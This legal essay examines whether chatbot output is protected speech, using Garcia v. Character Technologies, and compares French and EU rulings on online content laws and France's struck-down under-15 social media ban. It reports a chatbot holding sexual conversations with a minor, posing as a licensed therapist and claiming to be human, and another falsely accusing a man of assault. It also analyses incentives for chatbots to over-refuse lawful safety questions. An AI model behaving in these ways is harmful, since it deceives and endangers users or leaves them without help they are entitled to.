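The best-known American case began with the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida. The order of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025) sets out his mother's allegations, which the judge had to assume were true at that stage of the case.

In April 2023, Sewell downloaded Character.AI, a companion chatbot app then rated for ages 12 and over. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations became romantic and sexual. Another character presented itself as a licensed therapist. Within a few months he had withdrawn from his family and left the basketball team, and he wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without one of the characters. A human therapist, who did not know about the app, diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed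 social media. His parents confiscated his phone in February 2024. Five days later he found it, exchanged a few last messages with the character and took his own life.

His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had supplied computing services and later licensed the company's model. Her claims included negligence, a defective product, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices. The defendants could raise the First Amendment as a defence even though no chatbot law was at issue, because damages for speech can restrict it as effectively as a statute can.

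Character Technologies asked the judge to dismiss Garcia's whole case on free-speech grounds. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?*, a paper from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes the company's two main arguments. The first was that courts had repeatedly dismissed negligence and product claims against media companies over harmful speech, including speech blamed for a minor's suicide. The second was that a win for Garcia would violate the right of the app's other users to receive speech, partly because she wanted an order that would change how the chatbots worked.

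In a ruling on 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway first accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, as the Supreme Court had once let a beer seller assert the rights of young men whom Oklahoma barred from buying beer. In a footnote she added that the chatbot itself is not a "person" and has no constitutional rights.

The company then had to show that the output was speech. It compared its characters to people on social media and to characters in video games, which the Supreme Court protected in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*. Conway replied that games are protected because they communicate ideas, and that the company had to explain how its output was similar. She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case on content moderation. Barrett had asked whether a human being makes an expressive choice when a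 platform lets a language model decide which posts are "hateful". Conway thought Character.AI's output was closer to that situation than to an algorithm that carries out its owner's instructions, and she was "not prepared to hold" that it was speech "at this stage".

Courthouse News overstated the ruling when it reported that Conway had said large language models are not speech. She left the company free to argue again, with evidence, that their output is speech. *The Listener's First Amendment* points out that Conway decided who may invoke the users' rights but postponed the question of whether those rights cover the output.

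She also allowed the product claims to continue, treating the app as a product only so far as the harm came from defects in the app and not from "ideas or expressions" within it. The alleged defects were that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and had characters imitate human mannerisms. A missing age check is easy to separate from what a character says, but mannerisms are harder to separate because the characters' "Uhm" and their claims to be real people are part of the text.

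The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, urged an immediate appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), arguing that the order had ignored many of the people whose rights were at stake. But a defendant has no automatic right to appeal at that point. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so the case ended without a trial, and the order binds no other court. The company was bankrupt by October, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

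### Later rulings and pending cases

Judges have since come close to addressing this question. In *Starbuck v. Google*, a conservative activist sued Google because Bard, the predecessor of its Gemini chatbot, had falsely accused him of sexual assault. In July 2026, Delaware judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), Adams called it "a new frontier for defamation law" but decided the motion on ordinary precedents and left the novel issues for later.

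The case weakens the view that chatbot output conveys nothing, because a text must convey something to damage a reputation. It does not show that the output is protected, since defamation is speech that courts may penalise. Still, a defamation claim requires the chatbot's reply to be a statement, while a plaintiff in a suicide case has good reason to argue that the reply is not speech.

In a California ruling of August 2026, the judge regarded personalised feeds for minors as a "mirror" of users' own interests and not as free speech, according to *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026). A state could argue the same about a companion chatbot that adapts to its user. But a feed arranges posts that other people wrote, which can remain available without the personalised ranking, whereas a chatbot's reply does not exist until the chatbot produces it.

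More decisions are likely. In June 2026 the plaintiffs in a suicide case against Google argued that Gemini's outputs "are not speech at all" (MLex, *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue*, 2026). In October the widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University contested OpenAI's First Amendment defence (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). A San Francisco court is coordinating twelve product-liability cases over ChatGPT (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). Eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

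### A defective product or speech?

The argument for treating a chatbot as a product starts with the claim that its output has no speaker. Garcia's lawyers, quoted in Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*, said that the First Amendment protects "expressions of human volition", and that Character.AI merely parrots predicted responses without understanding them. The Preamble's *When Words Aren’t Speech* compares a language model to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that answers questions at random with no intent to communicate. On this view, a family whose child dies should be able to sue over a dangerous chatbot as it could over a dangerous car. In Senate testimony, Garcia (2025) also objected to a memory function that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids", a complaint about how the service works rather than about any particular sentence it produces.

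Defenders of speech protection reply that chatbot output can reflect the expressive choices of both creators and users, as EFF and the Center for Democracy & Technology told the court in *Garcia*. The two groups also warned that, without protection, a government might ban chatbots that criticise it. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, likewise prefers protection to letting the government decide what AI may say. The risk of censorship is a serious problem for the claim that output is never speech. If chatbot output is like a Magic 8 Ball's, a law forbidding chatbots to mention a president's failures would raise no free-speech issue, which few of the companies' critics would accept. Iorio, who thinks much of chatbot design is not expressive, called government control over information and viewpoints probably the largest First Amendment danger in this field.

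AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* accepts that speech protection would probably defeat most injury claims, including negligence claims, unless the plaintiff could meet the Supreme Court's demanding test for incitement to violence. A claim that a chatbot slowly deepened a child's despair would rarely meet that test. The plaintiffs in the Gemini case argue that a company gains no right to sell a dangerously designed product just because the product imitates human language. Ruane, who favours protection, pointed out that the First Amendment has never been absolute and that courts still have to work out when a harmful reply can lead to liability, and for whom.

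Calling a chatbot a product does not determine whether its text is protected expression. A book is also a product, and its publisher could be liable for a toxic binding without being liable for what the book says. Two senators have proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would apply product liability law to AI systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. Congress can create product liability claims, but it cannot remove constitutional protection from a text by calling its source a product.

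A better test is whether the company could have fixed the alleged defect without changing what the chatbot says. Adding an age check, a parental control or a reporting button would leave every reply as it was, but stopping a character from professing love would change the replies. Conway's order fits this test fairly well, except for the human mannerisms. The test matters most for legislation on those mannerisms, because many chatbot bills try to reduce children's emotional dependence by controlling how the chatbot talks.

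### If only the user's right counts

Even if a court decides that the provider does not speak through its model, and protects only the user's right to receive the replies, the state would still have to justify age limits, age checks that deter adults, and content duties that make a chatbot withhold lawful information on subjects such as contraception. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) regards the user's right as the key one whether or not the provider is also speaking.

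The provider's position would change more. A company that must announce every hour that its chatbot is a machine might object that the state is forcing it to speak. If the chatbot's words are not the company's speech, that objection largely fails, and users lose little from an accurate reminder. Limits on notifications or on memory between conversations would also be easier to defend. A user could still complain that a chatbot without memory gives worse answers, but would have to show what information the rule had kept from them.

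The company might still be the party in court. The court in *Garcia* let the company argue on its users' behalf, although Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, found it unclear what First Amendment role a company has if it does not claim to be the publisher. The European Court of Human Rights is stricter and requires the applicant to be a victim of the violation. If a provider has no expression right of its own, a child or an adult user would have to bring the Article 10 complaint.

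The user's right is also a right against the state, so it does not oblige a company to offer anyone a chatbot. If a provider excludes under-18s for its own commercial reasons, a 16-year-old has no free-expression claim against the government. But if it excludes them because a statute makes young users too expensive to serve, the 16-year-old can argue that the statute caused the exclusion. A legislature that leaves companies to impose the ban may therefore still face review.

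## What did the rulings on copyright enforcement and online hate decide?

Before any legislature regulated chatbots, French and EU judges reviewed laws against music piracy, hate speech and terrorist propaganda online. The arguments were about who decided that something was illegal, how quickly it had to be removed, what a company risked by leaving it up, and when a judge could step in. Hardly anyone disputed the aims of the laws.

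### HADOPI: cutting off a household's internet

In spring 2009 the French parliament passed a law against illegal downloading. It made internet subscribers responsible for ensuring that nobody used their connection to copy protected works, and created an agency, HADOPI, to enforce that duty. Copyright holders' agents would give HADOPI the internet addresses of suspected copiers, and HADOPI would send the subscriber a warning. If the problem recurred within a year of a registered warning, a committee of the agency could cut off the connection for two months to a year, during which the subscriber could not sign up with another provider. The committee could also order the subscriber to secure the connection, or offer a settlement that suspended access for one to three months.

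Deputies referred the law to the Constitutional Council, which struck down these sanctions in its *Décision no 2009-580 DC du 10 juin 2009* (2009). This ruling was the first to derive the freedom to use online services from the 1789 Declaration. The Council accepted that parliament may limit this freedom, and that fighting piracy protects property, which is also a right under the Declaration.

The law failed mainly because parliament gave the power to impose penalties to HADOPI's committee, which was not a court. French agencies may impose penalties if the statute protects the rights of the accused. But the committee's power extended to the whole population, and it could stop people from expressing themselves from their own homes. *Decision no. 2009-580 DC of 10 June 2009* (2009), in the Council's English translation, says parliament could not give an agency such power to protect copyright,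 "irrespective of the guarantees accompanying the imposition of penalties", so a fairer procedure inside the agency would not have saved the law.

The Council also objected to the burden of proof, which it considered a presumption of guilt. Once an agent had traced illegal copying to a connection, the subscriber would have had to prove that somebody else had used it fraudulently, for example that a neighbour had guessed the wifi password.

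Much of the law survived, including the warnings and the duty to watch over one's internet connection. Copyright holders could still collect internet addresses, but only to bring cases to court. (The EU Court returned to HADOPI's use of identity data in 2024.) The Council also let courts order "any measures" against anyone able to help stop an infringement, as long as those measures were strictly necessary. That power was much vaguer than HADOPI's, but a judge would exercise it after hearing both sides.

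### The repaired law

Parliament passed a second law within months. This time a criminal court would impose the suspension, as an additional penalty for copyright offences committed online. The maximum was still a year, and the ban on switching providers remained. Subscribers who were grossly negligent about securing their connection after a registered warning could lose access for up to a month. HADOPI would still record the facts before trial, and it would notify the internet provider of the court's sentence.

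In *Décision N° 2009-590 DC* (2009), the Council upheld almost all of this. The deputies had objected to letting a single judge decide these cases, or rule on the file without a hearing under a simplified procedure called a penal order. The Council found that the scale of online piracy justified both. It then asked only whether the suspension was manifestly disproportionate to the offence, and decided it was not. It did not separately test the suspension as a limit on expression.

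So in October the Council accepted a year's suspension of internet access imposed by a judge, after rejecting the same penalty in June, when an agency would have imposed it. The change mattered because judges now had to decide whether the evidence established guilt, and a defendant could object to a penal order. How much this protected subscribers is still open to question, since a judge might rarely disagree with the agency when working from files it had prepared.

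The Council struck down one paragraph of the repaired law, which let copyright holders claim damages through a penal order but did not say how to make the claim or what would happen if they objected to the result. The Council held that parliament had to write those rules itself, and it applied the same principle to age checks in its 2026 decision on social media.

### The Avia law: one hour or 24 hours to remove a post

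The next major case concerned a law against online hate proposed by the deputy Laetitia Avia. Parliament passed it in May 2020, and senators referred it to the Council. The law contained two removal duties.

The first concerned official removal demands. An administrative authority could already ask a website to remove terrorist material or sexual images of children, and could have internet providers block the material if it remained after 24 hours. The Avia law reduced the deadline to one hour and introduced a penalty of a year in prison and a fine of 250,000 euros for missing it.

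The second duty would have required large platforms to remove a post within 24 hours of any user reporting it, with no involvement from the authorities. It applied to posts that manifestly fell under one of a long list of offences, including incitement to hatred, denial of crimes against humanity, sexual harassment, and pornography that a minor might see. Each failure could have cost the platform 250,000 euros.

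The Council struck down both duties in *Décision n° 2020-801 DC du 18 juin 2020* (2020). It agreed that sexual images of children and incitement to terrorism are serious abuses of free expression. But the one-hour rule let the administration alone decide what was illegal, even when the illegality was not obvious. A website could appeal, but the appeal did not suspend the demand and no judge could rule within the hour, so a website that waited for a ruling risked the prison sentence. Parliament still had to provide a check on the officials, even when the aim was to protect children.

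The 24-hour duty raised a different problem because it required platforms to decide whether reported posts were illegal. They had to examine every report, however many arrived, and check each post against all the listed offences, not just the one the user had named. Some of these offences are technical, and others depend on context. The same insult may be illegal as an attack on a religious group but lawful when a novelist quotes it. The Council called 24 hours "particularly short" for such work. It also found that the statute's defence for platforms was too unclear to rely on, that there was no defence for a platform that received a large number of reports at once, and that the fine applied from the first failure. Together, these features could only encourage platforms to remove whatever users reported, whether or not it was illegal.

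The law included safeguards against this risk. According to Revue Politique et Parlementaire, a user who made an abusive report faced a year in prison and a 15,000-euro fine, and the platform had to let the author contest a removal if it knew who the author was. The broadcasting regulator would also have considered excessive removals when assessing a platform's conduct. The Council did not discuss these safeguards when it struck down the duty. They would probably have helped only a little, because a penalty for abusive reports does not deter honest mistakes and an author can contest a removal only after the post has gone. Platforms also faced the criminal fine only for leaving illegal posts up.

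The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, welcomed the decision in *La « mesure-phare » de la loi Avia reçoit un coup fatal* (2020). The court also struck down most of the law's other provisions because they depended on the removal duties. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the remaining provisions created an observatory on online hate, a specialist prosecution office and a simpler way to report illegal content. A later bill on respect for the principles of the Republic revived one measure from the work on the Avia law and tied it to a court ruling, according to a committee record of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house.

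### Why companies remove too much

The Council's argument about incentives applies to any law that punishes a company for what it leaves up but not for what it takes down. Suppose, for example, that a platform earns one euro from keeping a post online, and an illegal post that stays up has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to a 250,000-euro fine. Each illegal post left up then costs the platform 250 euros on average, so it saves money by deleting any post with more than a 1-in-250 chance of being illegal. Among posts right at that threshold, it would delete 249 lawful ones for every illegal one.

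These figures are invented, and real platforms have reasons to be less cautious. They lose users if they delete too much, and a prosecutor might have to prove that a platform left the post up on purpose. The Council inferred the incentive from the text of the law. It ruled before the law took effect and cited no data on how many lawful posts platforms delete under similar rules.

The calculation also shows how four features missing from the Avia law could weaken the incentive to remove doubtful posts. More time lets moderators find out whether a doubtful post is illegal. A defence for careful review and a penalty reserved for repeated failures both make a fine for an honest mistake less likely. A short list of clearly defined offences leaves fewer doubtful posts.

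Over-blocking can also happen without fear of a fine, because filters make mistakes. Software that recognises a song cannot necessarily distinguish a pirated copy from a parody that uses the same tune. This problem was central to the EU copyright cases.

### Terrorist content: one hour upheld

In August 2022 the Council upheld a French law that looked very similar to the Avia law's one-hour rule. As in the Avia law, an administrative authority would order the removal of terrorist content, an appeal would not suspend the order, and the penalty was a year in prison and 250,000 euros. The Council's press release on *Décision n° 2022-841 DC du 13 août 2022* (2022) gives the main reasons for the different outcome.

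One reason was that the Council had less to review. The one-hour deadline came from a 2021 EU regulation, and the French law only adapted national rules to it. The Council does not review French provisions that merely carry out precise EU rules, unless they threaten a principle inherent in France's constitutional identity. The deputies who referred the law argued that free expression online was such a principle. The Council found it could review the choices the regulation left to France, which were the authority, the form of appeal and the penalty. It therefore did not decide whether a one-hour deadline would be constitutional in a purely French law.

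The other reason was that the new system had safeguards that the Avia law lacked. The regulation defined terrorist content precisely and excluded material published for education, journalism, art or research, as well as controversial opinions in public debate. Each order had to explain why the content was terrorist. Every order also went to an independent expert at Arcom, the media regulator that had absorbed HADOPI that January. The expert could go to court if the authority refused to withdraw an irregular order. The Council concluded that the authority was not the only judge of what counted as terrorist.

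A website could also challenge an order before an administrative court, which had to rule within 72 hours. An appeal court then had a month to rule. In the meantime, the website had to preserve the removed content so that it could restore it if it won. A website committed no offence while circumstances beyond its control prevented it from complying, or while the order contained obvious errors or too little information.

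The 72-hour deadline for a ruling was probably the most important of these changes. An independent expert, then at the data-protection authority, had already been checking removal demands under the law that Avia amended, but the Council still struck down the one-hour rule in 2020. The new deadline only partly answered the Council's 2020 objection that a website could not get a ruling before it had to remove the content. In 2022 a website still had to remove the content first, but it could get a ruling soon afterwards. Three days may be too long to wait when the content is a video of a protest that is still going on.

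Opponents continued the dispute under EU law in November 2023, when La Quadrature du Net (2023), a French digital-rights group, and other organisations challenged a decree issued under the 2022 law. They argued that the EU regulation itself violates the right to free expression in the EU Charter, and they wanted the EU Court to rule on its validity.

Two further decisions show that the Council does not always require a judge to act first. *Décision n° 2022-1016 QPC du 21 octobre 2022* (2022) upheld a consumer-protection law that lets officials order search engines and other services to delist websites whose content is manifestly illegal. The services have at least 48 hours to comply, which leaves time to go to a judge. In May 2024 the Council accepted that an agency could have pornography sites blocked for failing to keep minors out. Vallaud (2026), in *Saisine du Conseil constitutionnel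 sur la loi visant à protéger les mineurs*, quotes the safeguards the Council relied on. The site had 15 days to answer the agency's observations and another 15 to comply with a formal notice, and the agency had to reconsider the block at least once a year.

These cases are compatible with the HADOPI ruling because the agencies acted against particular websites, whereas the HADOPI law would have let an agency cut a person off from the whole internet.

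### The EU Court and copyright filters

The Court of Justice of the European Union, or EU Court, dealt with filters, which check everything automatically, including material nobody has complained about. In the French cases, somebody had to identify a post or a subscriber first.

The first case began in 2004, when SABAM, a Belgian society that collects royalties for composers and authors, sued the internet provider Scarlet because its customers were sharing music illegally. A Brussels court ordered Scarlet to make it impossible for customers to send or receive SABAM's music through file-sharing software. Scarlet appealed, and the appeal court asked the EU Court whether EU law allowed such an order.

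In *Scarlet v SABAM* (2011), the EU Court ruled that the internet provider Scarlet could not be ordered to filter its network for copyright infringement. The filter would have examined all electronic communications on the network, for every customer, as a preventive measure, at Scarlet's sole expense and for an unlimited time. EU law prohibits states from imposing a general duty on such providers to monitor the information they transmit or store for their users. The Court also found that the order failed to balance copyright fairly against Scarlet's freedom to do business and its customers' rights to data protection and information. The ruling did not depend on whether filtering was technically possible, which a court-appointed expert had reported it might be, despite many obstacles.

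In February 2012 the Court ruled the same way in a case between SABAM and Netlog, a social network that stored its users' profiles and files. The prohibition on general filtering therefore protected websites that host content as well as companies that only transmit it.

Ten years later the Court accepted a form of filtering. A 2019 directive had made large content-sharing platforms liable for copyrighted works that users upload without permission. A platform can avoid liability if it tries to get a licence, makes its "best efforts" to block works that copyright holders have identified, quickly removes any that still appear, and tries to stop users from uploading them again. Poland asked the Court to annul the duties to block identified works and prevent repeat uploads, because they forced platforms to check every upload by machine. It did not object to the duty to remove works quickly.

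In *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022), the Court agreed with Poland that the directive would require platforms with many uploads to use automatic filters. At the hearing, nobody defending the directive could name an alternative. The EU institutions argued that they were not responsible for any resulting limit on speech because the directive did not mention filters. The Court disagreed and called the limit "the direct consequence" of the liability rules. A legislature is therefore responsible for over-blocking if its penalties leave companies no other practical way to comply.

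Poland still lost, because the Court found enough safeguards in the directive. The most important is a clear rule that filters must not block lawful uploads. National law must also let users upload quotations, criticism, parodies and similar material. A platform is liable only for works about which the copyright holder has supplied the necessary information. If it blocks something by mistake, the user can complain, have a human review the decision and go to court. The directive also requires the European Commission to consult platforms, copyright holders and users, and to issue guidance.

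Another safeguard avoids the problem that defeated the Avia law. According to the Court's press release, *Judgment in Case C-401/19 Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), a platform need not block an upload if it would have to assess the upload independently to know that it was unlawful. A filter can match an uploaded film to a copy the studio has supplied, but deciding that a remark is an illegal insult requires the kind of independent assessment that the Avia law demanded from platforms within 24 hours.

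But the Court did not test whether any filter can achieve the result these safeguards require. It repeated its earlier ruling that a filter violates free expression if it cannot adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content. If the available filters cannot recognise parody, a platform has to choose between blocking some lawful uploads and risking liability. The Court left much of this problem to the member states, which must balance the rights fairly when they apply the directive. Verfassungsblog's *Between Filters and Fundamental Rights* (2022) says the judgment "saved" the rule and could affect content moderation well beyond copyright.

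### How the answers fit together

| Measure | Who decides | How fast | Penalty | Role of a judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First HADOPI law | Agency | After a warning and a further breach | Up to a year offline | None before the penalty | Struck down |
| Second HADOPI law | Criminal court | After a trial or penal order | Up to a year offline | Imposes the penalty | Upheld |
| Avia law, official demands | Administration | One hour | One year in prison, €250,000 | Cannot rule in time | Struck down |
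| Avia law, users' reports | Platform | 24 hours | €250,000 per failure | None before removal | Struck down |
| 2022 law on terrorist content | Administration, with an independent check | One hour, set by the EU | One year in prison, €250,000 | Rules within 72 hours of a challenge | Upheld |
| Filter in *Scarlet* | Internet provider's software | During transmission | Periodic payments for non-compliance | Orders the filter, but does not review each block | Incompatible with EU law |
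| 2019 copyright directive | Platform's software, using copyright holders' information | Before publication | Liability for infringement | Available after a complaint | Upheld |

The same one-hour deadline and penalty appear in a law that failed and in one that survived, so speed and penalties did not decide these cases by themselves. A short deadline is easier to defend if an official identifies the content and gives reasons, because the company then has less to work out. If the company must also decide what is illegal and is penalized for a wrong guess, the deadline is much harder to defend.

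A court can order a website to restore a video after three days, but it cannot make up for a year without internet access. This may explain why the Council required a judge to rule before access was cut off in HADOPI but accepted a ruling after the removal of terrorist content. The Council did not make this comparison, however, and the two decisions are hard to compare directly because the 2022 rules came from the EU.

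### Where chatbots differ

Panot (2026), in *Recours au Conseil constitutionnel sur la proposition de loi*, relied on both the HADOPI and Avia rulings to challenge France's social media ban for under-15s. The comparison was natural because teenagers use social networks to speak to other people, and a ban silences them. The copyright and hate-speech laws also silenced people, through companies that had little reason to defend them.

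When a provider stops its chatbot from describing a method of suicide, it changes its own system's output rather than deleting a user's post. The EU rules in *Scarlet* and *Poland* concern information that users supply, so a provider could not easily use them to resist a duty to check its chatbot's replies. They are more relevant to a duty to scan what children write. Permanently scanning every child's messages would resemble the filter in *Scarlet*, although it is uncertain whether a chatbot counts as a service that transmits or stores information for its users.

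The provider also has more control over its chatbot's replies than a platform has over strangers' posts. It can train the model and test it before release, so a legislature can reasonably expect more from it. But a chatbot replies within seconds, so no judge or official could examine each answer first. A court would have to look for other safeguards, such as clear definitions of what the chatbot must not say, a defence for providers that took reasonable care, and penalties for repeated failures instead of a single bad reply.

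A provider that faces a large fine for a harmful answer but no penalty for an unnecessary refusal still has an incentive to refuse too often. A 15-year-old who asks how to recognise an overdose because a friend has taken pills might get no answer. Such mistakes are harder to correct than the wrongful deletion of a post. Someone whose post is deleted knows what was removed and can ask for it back, but a child cannot tell what the chatbot would have said without the filter, and winning a complaint a week later would not help the friend. Still, the child may be able to rephrase the question or find the answer elsewhere, so a court might consider each refusal a smaller loss than the removal of a person's own words.

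Chatbot laws are in one respect harder to justify than the Avia law, because many of the replies that legislators want to keep from children are lawful. The posts on the Avia law's list were criminal offences, and the Council treated them as abuses of free expression from the start. No criminal law forbids telling a lonely teenager "I love you", for example, so a government that bans a companion chatbot from saying it must first show why those words are harmful when they come from a machine.

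## Why was France's social media ban for under-15s struck down, and would a chatbot age limit fare better?

France's Constitutional Council struck down the ban on 14 August 2026 because it closed nearly every social network to every child under 15, regardless of the network's risks or the child's circumstances. A ban on all chatbots would have the same fault. An age limit that parents can lift, or limits on particular features, would stand a better chance. It is harder to predict whether a ban on companion chatbots would survive.

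### How parliament arrived at a blanket ban

An earlier French law, from 2023, required social networks to refuse users under 15 unless a parent agreed, but it never took effect because it conflicted with EU law. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU decides what platforms must do to protect minors. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines that let member states set their own minimum age, and Laure Miller introduced her bill that November.

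In its *Avis sur une proposition de loi* (2026), the Conseil d'Etat suggested a way around the remaining EU problem. Miller's draft required social networks to refuse access to children, and the Conseil d'Etat suggested prohibiting children from accessing the networks instead. Their access would then count as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, and platforms' existing duties over illegal content would apply.

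The Conseil d'Etat also found the ban too broad. Reports had documented harm on TikTok, X, Facebook and Reddit, but the bill's definition also covered hobby and mutual-help sites, games with shared spaces, and networks run by a school or a place of worship. The bill also left no room for a child's maturity or a parent's judgment. The Conseil d'Etat therefore proposed that a decree close the dangerous networks to all under-15s and that parents decide about the rest. One parent's permission would be enough, and the parent could withdraw it at any time. The permission system would run on the child's device, so that platforms would have no new duty.

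The National Assembly still passed a blanket ban in January 2026. In March the Senate adopted the two tiers instead, as its *Tableau comparatif* shows. The digital minister would list the harmful networks after consulting Arcom, the media regulator. For any other network, a child would need a parent's consent specifying the permitted content, the hours of use and a daily maximum. Both chambers had Arcom supervise the ban, and the Senate also required it to consult the CNIL, the French data-protection authority, about age-verification systems.

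Most of this disappeared in July. France had notified the European Commission of the Senate's text, and the Commission replied on 6 July. Three days later the prime minister's office, Matignon (2026), announced a joint committee of the two chambers and asked for a compromise that could begin protecting children at the start of the school year.

*Rapport fait au nom de la commission mixte paritaire* (Miller and Morin-Desailly, 2026) records the committee's debate of 20 July. Catherine Morin-Desailly, the Senate's rapporteur, said the Commission had formally objected only to the clause on Arcom, which it considered redundant because EU and French law already defined the regulator's role. She regarded the objection as binding. The committee deleted the clause, which also removed the CNIL's role. Arthur Delaporte, a Socialist deputy, pointed out that the bill no longer mentioned age verification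 anywhere. Morin-Desailly answered that both authorities kept their general powers, but the Council later criticised the law on privacy grounds for not addressing age checks.

The Commission had made observations on the list of harmful networks but had not formally objected to it. When the rapporteurs asked for an explanation, its official spoke of a risk without giving the exact legal reason. Miller added that the Commission would have to examine the criteria for the list, which would take months. The committee dropped both the list and parental consent. In their petition to the Council, Vallaud and the other Socialist deputies quoted the Commission's observation that the minister's order would need more detailed criteria, which suggests that a list was possible with more time. EU law therefore forced the removal of the clause on the regulators, but the committee dropped the list mainly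 out of caution and haste.

The committee knew the text might be unconstitutional. Its chairman, Senator Laurent Lafon, called that danger very real and said that the Assembly and the government preferred to deal with the European risk first. When Louis Boyard, a deputy from the left-wing party La France insoumise, asked what would happen if the Council rejected the text, Miller responded by asking whether Boyard was a constitutional lawyer.

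Both chambers passed the bill the next day. The final version, the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi visant à protéger les mineurs* (2026), sets out the ban in one sentence, followed by a reference to the EU definitions and a short list of exceptions. The ban would have applied to new accounts from 1 September 2026 and to existing ones from January 2027.

### The aim was acceptable

In paragraph 10 of its decision, the Constitutional Council held that the law's aim of protecting younger children from risks such as addiction, isolation, pornography, harassment and fraud could justify limiting minors' access to social networks. The Socialist deputies had said they fully shared that aim. An age limit is therefore not unconstitutional in itself, and the Council did not suggest that 15 was the wrong age.

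### Too many services

The Council's objections to the ban's scope begin in paragraph 11. The ban covered any platform on which users can connect and communicate with one another, share content, and discover other users and content. It applied regardless of a network's features, content or dangers, even if its existing protections were adequate. A network that had screened out strangers and toned down its recommendations would still have been closed to under-15s, so its owner would have gained nothing from making it safer for them.

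The French government (2026) had tried to meet this objection in its written defence of 5 August by arguing that the definition already covered only dangerous services, because a service counted as a social network only if it recommended content or other users. The government said that recommendation systems can lead a teenager to more and more material about self-harm, so every network under the ban had at least one harmful feature. It also relied on a report by Anses, the French health and safety agency, which did not separate harmful networks from harmless ones.

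The Council did not discuss this argument, but its decision is incompatible with it. A knitting site that suggests the next pattern has a recommendation system, as TikTok does, but that doesn't make the two equally dangerous. The Anses report also counts against the argument. Vallaud's petition quoted its recommendation that minors should have access to networks that meet suitable technical specifications, which assumes that an acceptable network can exist.

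The law exempted online encyclopedias, educational and scientific directories, and platforms for free software or open-source educational projects. The government's examples were Wikipedia, GitHub and Scratch (a site where children write simple programs). In paragraph 12, the Council found these exceptions too limited. They left out communication apps, games with strong social features, and sites for sharing hobbies, information or help. They also left out networks that are connected with educational activities but are not themselves educational.

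The government had told the Council that private messaging and most online games already fell outside the ban. The parliamentarians who wrote it were less sure. In the joint committee, Delaporte said the minister's staff had told him the ban covered WhatsApp's community features, and members disagreed about whether it covered YouTube and games. He and three colleagues proposed to exempt private messaging, services designed for minors without open social features, and platforms whose social features were secondary. The committee refused because Morin-Desailly feared the Commission would object to any departure from the EU definitions. Those exemptions would have addressed many of the objections in paragraph 12.

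In paragraph 13 the Council concluded that the ban could reach services whose risks to minors' health and safety "ne sont pas établis" (are not established). This puts the burden on the state to show that the services it closes to under-15s are dangerous, although the Council did not say what proof it would accept. The Conseil d'Etat had used almost the same words in January, with largely the same examples.

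### No role for parents, no regard for the child

The other half of the reasoning, in paragraph 15, concerns the children. The Council noted that neither this law nor any other provision let parents, acting in the child's interest, lift the ban, narrow it or authorise particular services. It expected parents making that choice to be "dûment informés" (duly informed) about the risks and safeguards of those services.

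The government answered that requiring parental permission had already failed. French law already required a parent's agreement to open an account, because opening one is a contract and a minor cannot make a contract alone. But in a survey by Arcom, only 33 percent of parents said they monitored their children's digital activities. Among children aged 9 to 11, 73 percent of those from less educated households spent over two hours a day on screens, compared with 39 percent of those from more educated ones. The government argued that a uniform ban would protect all children equally, as the minimum age for buying alcohol does.

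These figures are a good argument against leaving the networks open and trusting parents to object. They are a weaker argument against a ban that parents can lift, because a child whose parents do nothing would stay off the networks. Parents could still give permission without thinking, or children could give it for them. A legislature could reduce these risks by requiring clear information and a real check that the person consenting is a parent.

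The Council then objected, in paragraph 16, that the ban involved no assessment of the risk to the individual child in light of age, maturity, family situation and the type of service. A parental exception would probably meet this objection, because the Council had just described how parents could make that assessment. Read literally, the objection would rule out every fixed age limit, since no statute can assess each child individually. The government had argued that the law did consider maturity because the ban did not apply to 15- to 17-year-olds, but the law still treated a six-year-old the same as a child one week short of 15.

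### What the conclusion leaves open

In paragraph 17 the Council combined these objections, saying that the legislature could not impose a general ban that kept minors off many online communication services without regard to each minor's situation or the services' risks. In paragraph 18 it held that the restriction was not suitable, necessary and proportionate.

The French law was not limited to dangerous services and did not allow for differences between children, so the Council did not have to decide whether one of these failures would have been enough to strike it down. On a strict reading, a future ban must meet both requirements, while on a lenient reading, a ban that met either one might survive. The Conseil d'Etat's plan supports the lenient reading, because it would have closed the dangerous networks to all under-15s with no parental exception, and the Council borrowed much of its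 reasoning about scope from the advice containing that plan. But the Council did not endorse the plan.

The Council also did not say which part of the test the law had failed. Panot and the other deputies of La France insoumise had focused on necessity, listing milder measures that included parental controls, stronger duties on platforms and limits on the most harmful features. The government replied that EU law prevented France from imposing duties on platforms, so parliament could not adopt those measures. It made the same objection to a list of harmful networks, and added that children would move to unlisted ones. The Council did not mention the Digital Services Act in its reasoning. It evidently did not accept that EU law's limits on French power excused a broader ban, but it did not explain why.

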